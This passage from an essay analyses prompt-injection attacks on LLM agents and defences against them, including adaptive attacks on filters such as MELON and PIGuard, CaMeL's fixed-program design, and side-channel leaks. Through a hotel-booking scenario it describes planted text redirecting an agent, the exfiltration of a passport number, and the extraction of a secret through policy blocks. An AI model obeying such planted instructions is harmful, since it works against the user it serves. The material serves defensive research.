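|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 1 | 95 | 30 |
| Filter B | 20 | 25 | 40 |

The minimax choice is filter B, although filter A looks 20 times better in the old test. In that test the attacker moves first, because he wrote his text years ago and the engineers designed the filter after seeing it. Once the service installs a filter, the attacker can try all three phrasings and keep the best. He then succeeds 95% of the time against A and 40% against B. In Stackelberg planning terms, the service is the leader and the attacker is the follower.

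Keeping the defence secret helps only a little if the attacker can see which attacks succeed. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call. The attack program succeeded 76% of the time without information about the second run, and 95% of the time when given that information.

A defence that survives a strong adaptive test may still be unsafe, just as a Go program that beats a trained adversary may still have a weakness. For example, on a selection of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while human participants together succeeded in all of them.

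### Fixing the plan before reading

A filter has to recognise every harmful phrasing. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, instead limits what any text can do, however the attacker phrases it. It builds on an earlier design by the programmer Simon Willison, and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. For the hotel booking, the program might look like this:

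```
results = search_hotels("York", "3 June")
prices = quarantined_model("List each hotel's price", results)
choice = hotel_with_lowest_price(prices)
book(choice)
```

A second, quarantined model reads the search results. It cannot call tools, and the privileged model never sees its output. Outside text can therefore fill in the values of `prices` and `choice`, but it cannot add a fifth line.

Willison's original design had only this separation, which left a gap. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. A sentence planted in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. Every step of the plan would be correct, but the document would go to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, who may read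 it. A policy can then require the agent to ask the user before sending an email to any address that isn't trusted.

For the hotel owner, the result depends on what he wants.

| Owner's aim | Agent that reads everything as one text | Agent with the fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Get the agent to email him the user's passport number | may succeed | fails, because the program has no email step |
| Get the agent to choose the Castle by asking it to | may succeed | may succeed, if the quarantined model returns a false price |
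| List a price of 70 and charge 140 | succeeds | succeeds |

The second row improves if the search tool returns prices as numbers, because the program can then compare them directly and no model has to read the description.

A program can also contain conditions, such as "if the cheapest hotel costs more than 100, ask the user". An attacker may be able to choose which branch runs but cannot add a new one. The user is safe only if every branch is acceptable, much as a strong plan has to work for every outcome of its actions.

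### What the separation costs

Of the ten defences Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it also reduced completed tasks the most on four of the five models. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, so CaMeL must have reduced them by more than a quarter on those four.

The design's effect on task completion depends on which of its parts are running. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on the policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss in completed tasks as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing programs. That is plausible for tasks that fail because the privileged model wrote a bad program, but better programming will not help with a request whose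 steps are unknown until the agent has read something.

One of Ma and colleagues' examples is a request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. The user wants the agent to take instructions from the page, so a plan written beforehand can't specify the actions. Filters also do worst on such requests. PIGuard let through 54.2% of adaptive attacks when the user left the action open, compared with 17.3% when the request named the action and all its details. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses tasks that require the agent to change its plan based on what it finds, so it may show better than AgentDojo how much defenses reduce an agent's usefulness in everyday use.

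Users also have more to attend to. Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and Willison worries that people who constantly have to approve actions will start to approve everything.

### What a sound plan leaves open

The main limit of a fixed plan is that injected text can still change the data the agent handles, as the false hotel price shows. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of an agent that sends the user's schedule to his boss. An injection in the calendar cannot change the recipient or add a step, but it can change the schedule that the boss receives. A fixed plan also gives no protection if the user copies a malicious sentence into the request.

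Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tracking. Suppose a program must not reveal whether a bank balance is above some limit. It sets a variable to "high", then changes it to "low" if the balance is below the limit. CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the variable never changes, so it stays unmarked and a later step may send it to an outsider. An outsider may also learn one yes-or-no fact per run from whether a policy blocked it, and CaMeL can repeat runs. Ten such answers are enough to identify one of 1,024 possible balances.

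Garby and colleagues' own system has a machine-checked proof that covers such leaks, except for what a run reveals by failing to finish. On the banking tasks, the system resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without policy checks. The proof is only about where data may flow, so it does not show that the data are true.

### Is the author of the text an opponent?

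The hotel owner is much like an opponent. He changes a real page, and the agent receives exactly the text that is there, just as the runner in Gleave and colleagues' experiment accurately saw the blocker on the ground. Ma and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the model, its tools or the user's request. The owner can respond to the agent's strategy by counting his bookings and rewriting his description. A correct model of the task would also include his ability to write anything he likes in one field of the search results. An agent that takes this into account can choose a better strategy in advance, such as CaMeL's fixed program.

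The planted text is arguably an input attack, because the user's task is still to book the cheapest hotel and the owner has not made the Abbey more expensive or filled its rooms. The agent books the Castle only because it is now working towards a different goal, as if someone had replaced the goal in a PDDL problem file. Restoring the original goal would remove the whole loss. This differs from an attack that cuts a road, because the road stays closed even if the planner's map is corrected.

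I find the second description more accurate for the sentence addressed to the agent, but the first more useful for testing a defence. A careful human reader would ignore that sentence, so the harm depends on a fault in how the agent treats its input. The same reader could still believe the false price, which makes the owner a deceiver, like the thief who feints towards the wrong gate. In both cases the owner can try again after a failure, which a test with a fixed list of texts leaves out.

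The same fault can cause harm without an attacker. If an email ends with a request, meant for a colleague, to forward it to the accounts department, an agent that was only supposed to summarise the email might forward it. A program that contains only reading and summarising steps prevents this too, because the protection doesn't depend on why the request is there.
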